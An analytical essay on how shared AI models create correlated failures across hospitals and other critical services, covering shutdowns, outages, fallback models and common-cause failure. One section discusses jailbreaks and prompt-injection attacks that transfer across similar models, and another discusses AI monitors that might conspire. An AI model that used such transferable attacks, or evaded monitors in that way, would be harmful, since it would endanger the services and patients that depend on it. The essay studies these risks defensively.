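Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the most confident that people can correct AI failures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, as they have with earlier general-purpose technologies. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible that ignores traffic laws on the way, and write that the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because they expect organisations to keep important decisions from a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

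Gradual adoption should catch many faults, but it gives less protection against a fault that arrives in an update after the model has been adopted. Tests also don't always predict performance. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They use it to explain why adoption in dangerous settings is slow, but it also shows that a faulty tool can get into hospitals before anyone finds the fault.

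They expect people to be able to correct failing systems. They mainly recommend resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. They favour early warning systems, competition and openly available models. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many applications would then share one model's weaknesses, as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s.

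They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. This is a good example of learning from a failure, but a stock exchange can close for a few minutes without much harm, unlike an intensive care unit.

Barak is more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, but he also thinks correction can work, for a different reason. He describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may misunderstand its task or pursue it in a way the user would hate, but does not secretly pursue an unrelated long-term goal. One AI system can therefore monitor another without the two conspiring, and extra monitors raise the chance of catching a failure. He does not claim that this will hold for more capable models, and he warns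 that bounded misalignment could still cause extreme harm where the stakes are high.

To catch a simultaneous failure, monitors need to not conspire with each other, and they also need to make different mistakes. If each of three monitors independently misses 20% of faults, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2³). If they run on the same model and miss the same faults, 20% still get through.

The same concern came up in an online discussion of the engineer Eric Drexler's model of advanced AI as many separate services. One participant worried that the services would inherit problems from a few shared base models, but thought it would help that a few developers could control those models. A commenter replied that components always fail, so designers need redundancy and uncorrelated failures, and that a market tending towards monopoly provides neither. In the commenter's example, a bug in the AI that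 runs an army sets off a coup, which several different systems might have prevented. Central control can make a known fault quicker to fix, but the fault does more harm before anyone finds it.

Philosophers have classified the ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI, and a goal-less model fits awkwardly into their scheme. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, identify four routes to survival:

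- technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

A model without goals could cause a lasting catastrophe if vital services depended on it and could not recover from its failure, even though it seems to belong under the third route, as a safe system, because it has no aim of destroying anyone. The fourth route is designed for hostile systems, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would work for ever, partly because any shutdown switch has some chance of failing. They do not discuss a switch that works but would do too much harm to use, although they come close when they describe "points of no return", where AI is so embedded in economic and personal life that people find it harder to resist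 its further development.

They also think an accident could lead to a ban on more powerful AI if it was large, AI had clearly caused it, and a small change to the system could not easily have prevented it. Accidents caused by a model without goals will often not meet the last condition, because engineers can usually find something to change. Societies have not given up cars, even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year. If engineers repaired a simultaneous failure within a week, most organisations would probably go back to the same model and depend on it as much as before.

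## How many critical services one fault can stop at once

Even a failure that people can correct may do great harm if it stops enough critical services at the same time. In the catastrophe argument, many critical services come to depend on one model (step 1), and one fault hits them together (step 2). Events in 2026 support step 2 fairly well. The evidence for step 1 is weaker, partly because most figures measure how widely services use AI rather than how badly they would cope without it.

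### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI tool that is unavailable on 1% of days. On average, ten hospitals are without it each day. That average is the same whether the tools fail independently or all run on one model and fail together, so it can't be used to estimate how bad the worst day could be.

The spread around the average is more informative. If K is the number of deployments that fail on a given day, its variance is

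Var(K) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of deployments, and p is the probability that any one of them fails on that day. The correlation between the failures of any two deployments is ρ (rho), which is 0 if one failure makes another no more likely and 1 if the two always fail together. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, indicates how far a typical day is from the mean.

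In the formula, each of the N deployments contributes its own variance, p(1 − p). Each deployment also pairs with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds ρp(1 − p), which measures how much the two tend to fail together. With 1,000 hospitals, there are 1,000 individual terms and 999,000 pairings, so even a small correlation can account for most of the variance.

In the hospital example, if failures are independent, the variance is Np(1 − p) = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. On nearly every day, fewer than 20 hospitals lose the tool, and more than 25 would lose it on the same day only about once in 175 years. If ρ is 1, the variance is 9.9 × 1,000 = 9,900 and the standard deviation is almost 100. On 99% of days no hospital loses the tool, and on the other 1%, three or four days a year, all 1,000 lose it at once.

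Shared faults matter because hospitals help one another. Suppose a hospital that has lost its tool diverts ambulances to four neighbours. If each neighbour's tool independently has a 1% chance of being down, the chance that all four are down is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If the same fault affects all five hospitals, the four neighbours are certain to have lost their tools too.

Real deployments fall between these extremes, where the variance can be misleading. Suppose that in one country, ten companies each supply 100 hospitals, and each company's model fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. Hospitals with the same supplier always fail together, and the average correlation over all pairs of hospitals is about 0.1. In a second country, one company supplies all 1,000 hospitals. Its model fails everywhere on 0.1% of days, and local faults such as a broken network cable bring each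 hospital's total to 1%. The average correlation is again about 0.1, so the variance is about the same, but one fault in a model can stop all 1,000 hospitals in the second country and only 100 in the first.

Both countries average ten failures a day, with a variance of 990. But in the country with one supplier, all 1,000 hospitals fail together about once every three years, while in the country with ten, that happens on one day in 10²⁰, or effectively never. Estimating the worst day therefore requires knowing what the deployments share.

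### The shutdown of 12 June 2026

In the largest known case of one cause stopping a model everywhere, the cause was a US government order, not a fault in the weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both for all its customers.

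The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. CXM's *What Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos Drama Really Means for Customer Experience Leaders* (2026) reports that, by some accounts, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

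Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 of them according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July, about 19 days after the order. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there separately.

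*Who pulls the plug?* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running throughout. Some organisations also kept access to an earlier version of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco among them, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

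The shutdown is good evidence for step 2. One decision cut off every customer in the world from a model within hours, and none of the usual technical precautions could have prevented it. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, which helps when one kind goes wrong but not when the company has to turn the model off on all of them.

The Fable 5 shutdown is poor evidence of how much harm such shutdowns do. The model had been public for only three days, too short for anyone to have rebuilt essential work around it, and customers who wanted a capable model could use Opus 4.8. Losing a model that hospitals had relied on for two years could do far more harm, especially if the order also covered the older models.

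The same cause could also affect several companies. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limiting it to a small group of vetted partners. This shows that two rival suppliers with separate models can be subject to the same decision, although a delayed launch does not interrupt service for existing users. CXM quotes Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that most leading models are either American and closed or Chinese and open. An order to an American company cannot switch off copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so using a mixture of the two would make failures less correlated.

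### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below are from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI develops Grok, and Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.

| Service | Main disruption, Pacific time | Cause given by the company |
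|---|---|---|
| Grok | From about 6:30, for about three and a half hours | Outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| Claude | About 6:30 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17, with further errors later | A routing error |

Going by these times, all three services were disrupted at once for 34 minutes, and Claude and Grok for more than two and a half hours. The disruptions were partial. OpenAI's error stopped some users from reaching ChatGPT, and Anthropic's errors affected three models, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

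A link between the Grok and Claude failures is plausible. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", the companies that use its computers, without naming them. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Anthropic did not say whether its infrastructure issue began there, and it also uses computers from several other companies.

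The case for a link is weaker for ChatGPT. Some users suggested that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded it, but OpenAI attributed the failure to a routing error. Xinhua reported that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

Simultaneous outages could plausibly be coincidence, because AI services fail so often. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives figures from the analytics company Ookla, based on problems that Americans reported on the website Downdetector. Ookla called a day highly disrupted if reports about an app exceeded ten times its daily median. Four major AI apps had 51 such days between them in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

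If Claude's and ChatGPT's bad days were independent, they would have coincided about once that quarter (90 × 39/90 × 2/90 ≈ 0.9). Three services failing within the same half-hour should be much rarer, and the Ookla count does not include Grok, so we can't tell from these figures what happened in September. Claude was also probably more reliable than they suggest. Few people reported problems with it in early 2025, which would have lowered its median, so some of its 39 bad days may reflect a growing number of users.

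One fault can affect several models at once. On 14 December 2025, a network routing mistake degraded Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet models together for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). The models have different weights, but they failed together because their requests travelled over the same network. So N, the number of deployments one fault can reach, may be larger than the number that use any one model.

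### How far critical services depend on AI models

News coverage and company statements about the two events describe no harm to hospitals, emergency services or utilities. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, an entry for 3 September with AI-generated text, lists consumers as those affected and mentions no physical harm. For 12 June, the closest connection to a critical service is a remark by the British MP Alistair Carns, quoted by CXM, that British hospitals "were piloting" the model. Patient care should not yet have depended on a model that was still being piloted.

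This lack of reports is good evidence that neither event caused a disaster, since a closed hospital or a failed emergency line would have made the news. It is weaker evidence that they caused no small harms. After the CrowdStrike failure, researchers could check measurements of hospital systems, but a report about chatbots would not show a delayed scan or a missed warning.

For step 1, the number of services that depend on a model matters more than the number that use it. If a shared fault makes a model unavailable at 1,000 hospitals, and only five of them have no other safe way to decide which patients go to intensive care, the fault has stopped a critical service at five hospitals.

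#### Hospitals

AI is common in hospitals, but the uses with good adoption figures are ones hospitals could do without fairly easily. A leading example is ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. According to HIStalk's *Healthcare AI News 1/28/26* (2026), 42% of US hospitals use Epic's record system, and 62% of those have adopted ambient documentation. That is about 26% of all US hospitals, not counting adopters that use other record systems.

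If the software stopped, clinicians would write the notes themselves. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* reports that one such product saved clinicians at the Cleveland Clinic 14 minutes a day, about 3% of an eight-hour day. If all clinicians at the 26% of hospitals used the software and lost it on the same day, American hospitals would lose about 0.26 × 3% = 0.8% of their clinicians' time, assuming hospitals are of equal size. On the recovery curve, Q would fall from 1 to about 0.992.

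Other hospitals report larger savings. One nurse at Mercy, a health system in Missouri, said the software saved about two hours in a twelve-hour shift. These reports were chosen to show the benefits, so they probably overstate what a typical hospital would lose if the software failed. The products also come from several suppliers, including Microsoft, Abridge and Ambience, though it is unclear whether they use different underlying models.

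A hospital comes to depend on time-saving software when it uses the saved time to cut staff hours or see more patients. If the software saved every nurse two hours a shift and the hospital cut its nursing hours by a sixth in response, losing the software would leave the wards a sixth short of the nursing hours they needed. Hospitals do not seem to have done this much yet with doctors' time. In a study at five academic medical centres, clinicians who used the tools had only about half an extra visit a week.

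People also depend less on AI tools that make mistakes. A small study at UC San Diego's health system found that Epic's tool for summarising patient records was useful but often missed relevant details and occasionally invented things, so clinicians had to check its work. Clinicians who still read the records can manage without the summary. As such tools improve, clinicians will have less reason to check them and will probably depend on them more.

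A hospital may not know how much it depends on generative AI. In a survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, 46% of nurses said they used generative AI at work, and most reported that their organisations lacked formal AI policies or training. A ward might rely on a chatbot to check drug interactions even though no manager has approved it or planned for an outage.

Dependence would be more serious if a model decided which patients to see first. *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (Salivio, 2026) describes a model that sorts requests from patients of the British health service and had only completed a pilot in June 2026. In tests it was more accurate than a control group of family doctors. Its developers trained a separate model for this task, so an outage at a chatbot company should not affect it. But if such a model worked well, many surgeries might adopt the same one.

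#### What real dependence looks like

The effects of a failure are very different when hospitals cannot do the work themselves. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, which processes blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Hospitals cancelled operations and delayed treatment, and blood stocks ran so low that officials warned they might have to reserve transfusions for the most critical cases.

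The disruption lasted for months. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* reports that services were fully restored by December 2024. The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* cites internal documents showing that, more than 18 months after the attack, at least one hospital group still lacked fully restored systems and had large backlogs of delayed results. The accounts may differ because a supplier can recover before its customers do.

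The Synnovis failure is a useful standard for comparison, although an AI model did not cause it and the harm was mostly confined to one part of one city. A surgeon who loses the laboratory cannot work out a patient's blood group, whereas a doctor who loses a note-taking tool can still write the note. People would depend on an AI model as much as on the laboratory if it did work that nobody on site could do well enough or fast enough.

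#### Cyber defence and software

The shutdown of 12 June most directly affected the people who defend computer networks, because Mythos is best at finding weaknesses in software. Even they had only begun to adopt it. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing June 12 2026* (2026) cites a White House official who said that CISA, the agency that protects US federal networks, did not yet use Mythos but would have access soon. California and Texas had joined an Anthropic programme to help state and local governments use AI to find weaknesses.

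A defender who loses such a tool keeps working but finds weaknesses later. If a team had been finding ten a week, a 19-day shutdown would delay about 27 discoveries, and attackers with other tools might find some of those weaknesses first. Defenders can use other tools too. Experts told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that defending against AI-driven hacking does not require the most advanced models. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including some from its competitors, could identify the same weaknesses Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report.

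Programmers may be more dependent than any other group mentioned here. On 3 September, Claude Code and Codex both had problems during the same half-hour, so a programmer who normally switched between them might have been able to use neither. An outage of a coding tool halts the writing of new software, but existing programs keep running unless they call the failed model themselves, as a customer-service assistant does.

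#### Power, water and emergency dispatch

It is unclear how far power, water and emergency dispatch depend on general-purpose models, and failures in these services could kill the most people. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the security company's industrial team, reports that industrial firms increasingly use AI tools, including large public models, for tasks related to operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Kaspersky sells security products and has an interest in drawing attention to this trend, but the claim is credible because engineers in other fields have adopted the same tools.

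How soon the loss of a model becomes dangerous depends on its task. A water company that uses a model to draft its maintenance schedule could manage without it for weeks. At a company that uses one to adjust the chlorine dose every few minutes, losing it would be dangerous within hours unless a simpler controller took over. Both companies would count as "using AI for operational technology" in a survey. Only disconnecting the model and watching what happens would show the difference.

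The evidence for step 1 is strongest for uses where AI would be easiest to replace, such as note-taking, and weakest for uses where a failure could kill people quickly. Neither the harmless events of 2026 nor the spread of AI shows how many critical services depend on a shared model.

### What limits the spread of a fault

A fault in a model rarely affects everyone who uses a product with that model's name. Organisations run different versions, configure them differently and give them different tasks, and a fault may occur only with a particular combination of version, configuration and task.

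Suppose a developer releases an update with a fault that appears only when the model reads tables and has permission to search the web. If 60% of deployments have installed the update, 50% allow web searches, 20% work with tables, and these three traits are unrelated, the fault reaches 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6% of deployments. But if hospitals tend to have all three traits, the fault could hit most hospitals even if it reaches few deployments overall.

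If the updated version stopped working altogether, all 60% would lose it, whatever their settings or tasks. Other things being equal, outages should therefore be more widespread than task-specific errors, though they are also much easier to notice.

Version differences limited the events of 2026. On 12 June, customers of Opus 4.8 noticed nothing, and the early testers who kept their preview of Mythos did so because they had a different version. Differences in settings can also limit how far a fault spreads. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. A fault in a classifier used only by Fable 5 would not affect Mythos 5, but a fault in the weights they share would affect both.

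Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 had a side effect that was limited to certain tasks. The company trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, and it stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. But it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. This affected programmers everywhere on the same day, while someone using the model to translate a menu probably never noticed. The programmers still got answers, because Fable 5 passes the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8.

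These limits are weaker if critical services resemble one another. Hospitals buy similar software from the same suppliers, face the same rules and ask models similar questions. A fault affecting 6% of all deployments would be a modest problem if they were a random mix of shops, schools and clinics, but a serious one if they were every hospital pharmacy in a country.

### What a shared weakness offers an attacker

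An attacker who finds a weakness in one deployment can try it on every other deployment that shares it. Suppose it takes 100 days of work to find a way to make an assistant ignore its instructions. If the same method works against 1,000 hospitals, that work comes to less than two and a half hours per hospital, plus the effort of getting the hostile text in front of each assistant. A weakness not worth looking for in one hospital's own software may therefore be well worth looking for in a model that all of them use.

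Using several models helps less if they share weaknesses, as distilled models can. In an October 2026 study, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues needed an average of only 5.4 distinct attacks to make all eight language models in a group, from five developers, give harmful answers to requests they should refuse.

The researchers then trained the eight models further on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The average fell to 4.1 after the first round and 3.8 after the second. In a group of six more similar models, five of them from one family, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. If 1,000 hospitals were divided evenly among six such models, each successful attack would therefore disable many more than one sixth of the hospitals on average.

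Part of the fall reflects weaker individual models. In a group of ten small language models, the share of attacks each model resisted fell by 5.3% during the training, but the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15%.

In a related experiment with simple image classifiers, groups built with different designs and training methods took more attacks to defeat than groups whose members differed only in their random starting point. Diversity therefore offers protection, but only if developers build the models differently. Using two brands may not be enough, because their models may have been trained on the same outputs.

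The study does not show that anyone could shut down hospitals in this way. The attacks made models produce harmful text, which is different from disabling a service, and the researchers could inspect the models' internals. An attacker would also have to reach each deployment, and hospitals can restrict what outside text their assistants read.

A weakness is also more useful to an attacker if it is broad. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole range. A narrow jailbreak might affect only deployments that do a certain kind of work, whereas a universal one could be useful against almost all deployments. Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it expects people to eventually find some for models like Fable 5.

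An attacker who knows of a weakness can also keep it secret and wait for a war, a storm or a public holiday, when hospitals are busiest and engineers are hardest to reach. This weakens one of the more reassuring points about models without goals, that their faults should be spread over ordinary days as well as bad ones because they do not choose when to fail. In the hospital example, the shared fault occurs on three or four days a year. If an attacker can choose the days, the yearly average matters much less than the condition of the hospitals on the worst day available.

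## Whether backups would work when the main model fails

In step 3 of the catastrophe argument, the backups fail too. If they worked, a fault that stopped the same model in a thousand hospitals might disrupt them for only a morning, because they could switch to something else while engineers repaired it. A backup may fail outright, perhaps because it has the same fault, or it may work but be too small or too slow for the load. A backup that fails outright needs repair, while one that can't handle the load needs more capacity.

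### Common-cause failure

Common-cause failure is the failure of a system and its backup from one shared cause. A spare pump installed next to the main one protects a plant against a worn bearing, but not against a flood that disables both. According to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the study of these failures, and the first guideline on modelling them traces to a 1975 study of reactor safety.

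The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers use, divides each unit's failures into two kinds. Let p be the probability that a unit fails on any one demand, meaning an occasion when the service needs it. A share β (beta) of those failures comes from causes that disable both units, and the rest come from causes that affect one unit alone. The probability that both fail is then approximately

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

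The first term is the chance that both units fail independently on the same occasion, and the second is the chance that a shared cause makes both fail.

Suppose a clinic's AI model and its backup are each down on 1% of days, so p = 0.01. If β is 0, both are down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If β is 0.1, the probability that both are down is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 11 days in 10,000, once every two and a half years. If β is 1, both are down on 100 days in 10,000, as often as the main model alone, so the backup adds nothing.

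When β is 0.1, shared causes account for 10 of the 11 days. Adding a third unit of the same kind would remove nearly all of the remaining day but would not reduce the other 10.

In step 3, the main model has already failed, so we need the chance that the backup is out as well. That chance is P(both fail) divided by p. In the clinic's case, it is 1% if the failures are independent and about 11% if β is 0.1.

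The formula describes one service, but the result for a whole country depends on whether services share the same backup. Suppose a backup has a one in ten chance of failing whenever the main model fails. If 1,000 hospitals each have a separate backup, about 100 lose both each time the main model fails. If they all rely on the same second model, there is a one in ten chance that all 1,000 lose both, and otherwise none do. As with a shared main model, sharing a backup leaves the average unchanged but makes the worst case far worse.

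Engineers can estimate β for pumps from the records of many similar pumps. Pairs of AI models have no comparable record, and a clinic can't estimate β from its own experience, because two years without a joint failure would be unsurprising whether β was 0 or 0.1. Testing does not solve this for the most demanding uses. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failure at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

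### Separately written programs that fail together

In "N-version programming", separate teams write several programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the programs making different mistakes. Engineers once hoped that using separate teams would achieve this, just as one might expect β to be close to 0 if different people design the main system and the backup.

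*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test. It used 27 programs that students had written independently, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

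Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both of the students' universities. Experience did not prevent shared faults, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

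Two systems that share no parts can also fail together, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose one emergency call in ten is hard to understand, and two triage models each misjudge 10% of the hard calls and none of the easy ones. Each model is wrong on 1% of all calls. Even if their mistakes on the hard calls are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of calls, or ten in 10,000. Multiplying their overall error rates would give only one in 10,000. If a storm raised the share of hard calls to half, both would be wrong on 50 in 10,000.

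Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from their result, which came from one problem and from programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They wrote that N-version programming might still work, only less well than theory predicted. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

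Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected. Among the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

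Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of all possible trios never failed. The worst trios failed on 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Backups with shared faults are therefore still useful, though less so than a calculation that assumes independent failures suggests.

### What each backup shares and how much it can carry

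An organisation that loses its model can turn to another company's model, an older version of the same one, a model with published weights running on its own computers, or people and ordinary software. Whether a backup is available depends on what caused the failure.

| Backup | Bad update to the main model | Fault from training data that many models share | Provider's data centre or network down | Government order to the provider |
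|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Available | May have the same fault | Available, unless both use the same supplier | Available, unless the order covers both |
| Older version from the same provider | Usually available | May have the same fault | Usually unavailable | Depends on the order |
| Open-weight model run locally | Available | May have the same fault | Available | Available |
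| People and ordinary software | Available | Available | Available | Available |

Being available is only half the matter, because a backup must also be able to carry the load.

#### Another company's model

β is above zero for models from different companies because they make some of the same errors and may share suppliers, as the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 suggested. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two models can have in common, including training data, an ancestor model, training methods and the tools around them. Choosing a different vendor changes the training methods and sometimes the ancestor, but usually leaves much of the training data the same. A hospital could therefore pay two companies and still have two models that misread the same abbreviation on a drug chart.

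For pairs in which one model writes software and another checks it, Ghanem proposes measuring overlap by dividing the rate at which faults get past both models by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the clinic with β = 0.1 has a ratio of about 11. Using a related measure, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that combining programs from different models gave 44% of the reliability gain expected under independence, compared with 24% to 27% when all the programs came from one model. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones, which suggests backups may be less reliable in emergencies.

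Switching to a backup model can lose the conversation. Suppose a patient tells a triage assistant that she takes blood thinners, and then the provider fails. If the clinic's software sends only her next message to another company's model, that model will reply promptly but without the information about blood thinners. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey, 2026) tested 750 such switches. Sending only the new message kept the service running but almost always lost the earlier conversation, whereas software that forwarded the history preserved it in 99.2% of cases. The problem is therefore fixable, but the fix has to be in place before the outage.

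The software that switches between models, often called a gateway, sits between the organisation and all its models, so a fault there can cut off the main model and the backup together. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of gateway failures based partly on stress tests and public bug reports, concludes that the most severe failures are silent ones, in which the gateway passes every health check while corrupting the content of messages. Organisations install gateways to depend less on one provider. This probably works for outages, but they then depend on the gateway as well.

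Load is the greater problem in a simultaneous failure. Suppose one provider answers 60 of every 100 requests in a country and its competitors answer the other 40. If that provider fails and the competitors have a quarter more capacity than they normally use, they can answer only ten of its 60 requests. The other 50 go unanswered even though the competitors' models are still working.

Automatic retries can make the overload worse. Most programs try again when a request fails, so thousands of them may send requests to the backup at the same moment, be refused and immediately try again. Pandey recommends that programs wait longer after each refusal and add a random delay, which spreads the requests out but does not add capacity.

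Giving priority to critical requests would help more. If only five of the 60 displaced requests come from hospitals and emergency services, the spare capacity could cover those five twice over. But competitors would have to know which requests are critical and serve them first, perhaps ahead of their own regular customers. If they answered displaced requests in random order, only one critical request in six would get through.

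A hospital that tests its backup model on an ordinary day will find plenty of capacity, because it is the only customer switching. The test will not show whether the backup could handle many customers switching at once.

#### An older version of the same model

Reverting to an older version of a model can undo a bad update, but it may not help with a fault that dates from pre-training, and it helps even less when the provider's infrastructure fails. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause in services that run language models. If the same is true at other providers, an older version running on the same servers would not protect against the most common kind of failure, because it would go down with the new one.

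An older version of the model can take over the load more easily than a competitor's model can. If the new version is faulty but the servers are sound, the provider can run the old version on the same chips. Capacity may still fall somewhat, because the old version might need more computing for each answer, and moving it onto thousands of machines takes time. But the provider doesn't have to make room for a surge of new users, so an older version that works could probably handle most of the load.

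But the old version may not be able to do the same job. Suppose a hospital has built a tool that reads a patient's entire record at once, and the older model can read only a fifth of that length. The tool will either stop working or, more dangerously, summarise the first fifth as if it were the whole record. The longer organisations build on a newer model's abilities, the less able an older one is to replace it, and providers eventually retire old versions.

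#### An open-weight model on local computers

Among AI backups, a model with published weights running on a hospital's own computers has the least in common with a closed main model. It needs no connection to the closed model's provider, it does not change unless the hospital changes it, and an order to that provider can't switch it off. It could still make some of the same errors as the main model because of similar training data or distillation.

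The quality of open models is now a fairly weak objection to using them as backups. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones on benchmarks. If benchmark scores are a good guide to the job, a service that worked well on the best closed model of late 2025 could probably work on the best open model a year later. But few hospitals could run the largest models on their own machines, and a smaller model would be further behind.

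Running a backup model is harder than choosing one. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and traced them mainly to the computing environment, the configuration and the deployment software, and less to flaws in the models. People may be more likely to report a program that won't start than a model that gives a subtly wrong answer, so the count probably understates wrong answers. It is still good evidence that a hospital cannot expect to download a model on the morning of an outage and have it working by noon. The hospital would need to have it installed, connected to its records and tested beforehand.

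A hospital's local backup can handle only as many requests as the hospital bought machines for. If staff send 2,000 requests in the busiest hour and the machines can answer 500, three quarters of the requests go unanswered even if the backup works perfectly. Buying enough machines for the full load would mean paying for equipment that sits idle nearly all year. Reserving the local model for the most urgent quarter of requests would be cheaper. A single hospital could rent more chips on the day, but this would not work if a thousand hospitals tried it in the same hour.

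#### People and ordinary software

Human backups don't share a failed model's weights, and they can do the work when every AI supplier is down. But a shared cause can weaken them too, because people get less practice at a task in every organisation where the model takes it over. They practise even less when the model is more reliable, so they may be least able to take over after it has worked well for years.

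The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' skill is commonly measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to flag possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 before the AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Budzyń's team had expected experience to protect the doctors, and told The Hospitalist that even highly skilled practitioners could be influenced.

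Detection fell after AI arrived, but the study's design does not show that AI caused the fall. Once the centres had the tool, they decided at random which examinations would use it. This made the later examinations with and without AI comparable with each other, but not with the earlier ones. A different mix of patients, a heavier workload or another change at the centres could explain part of the fall.

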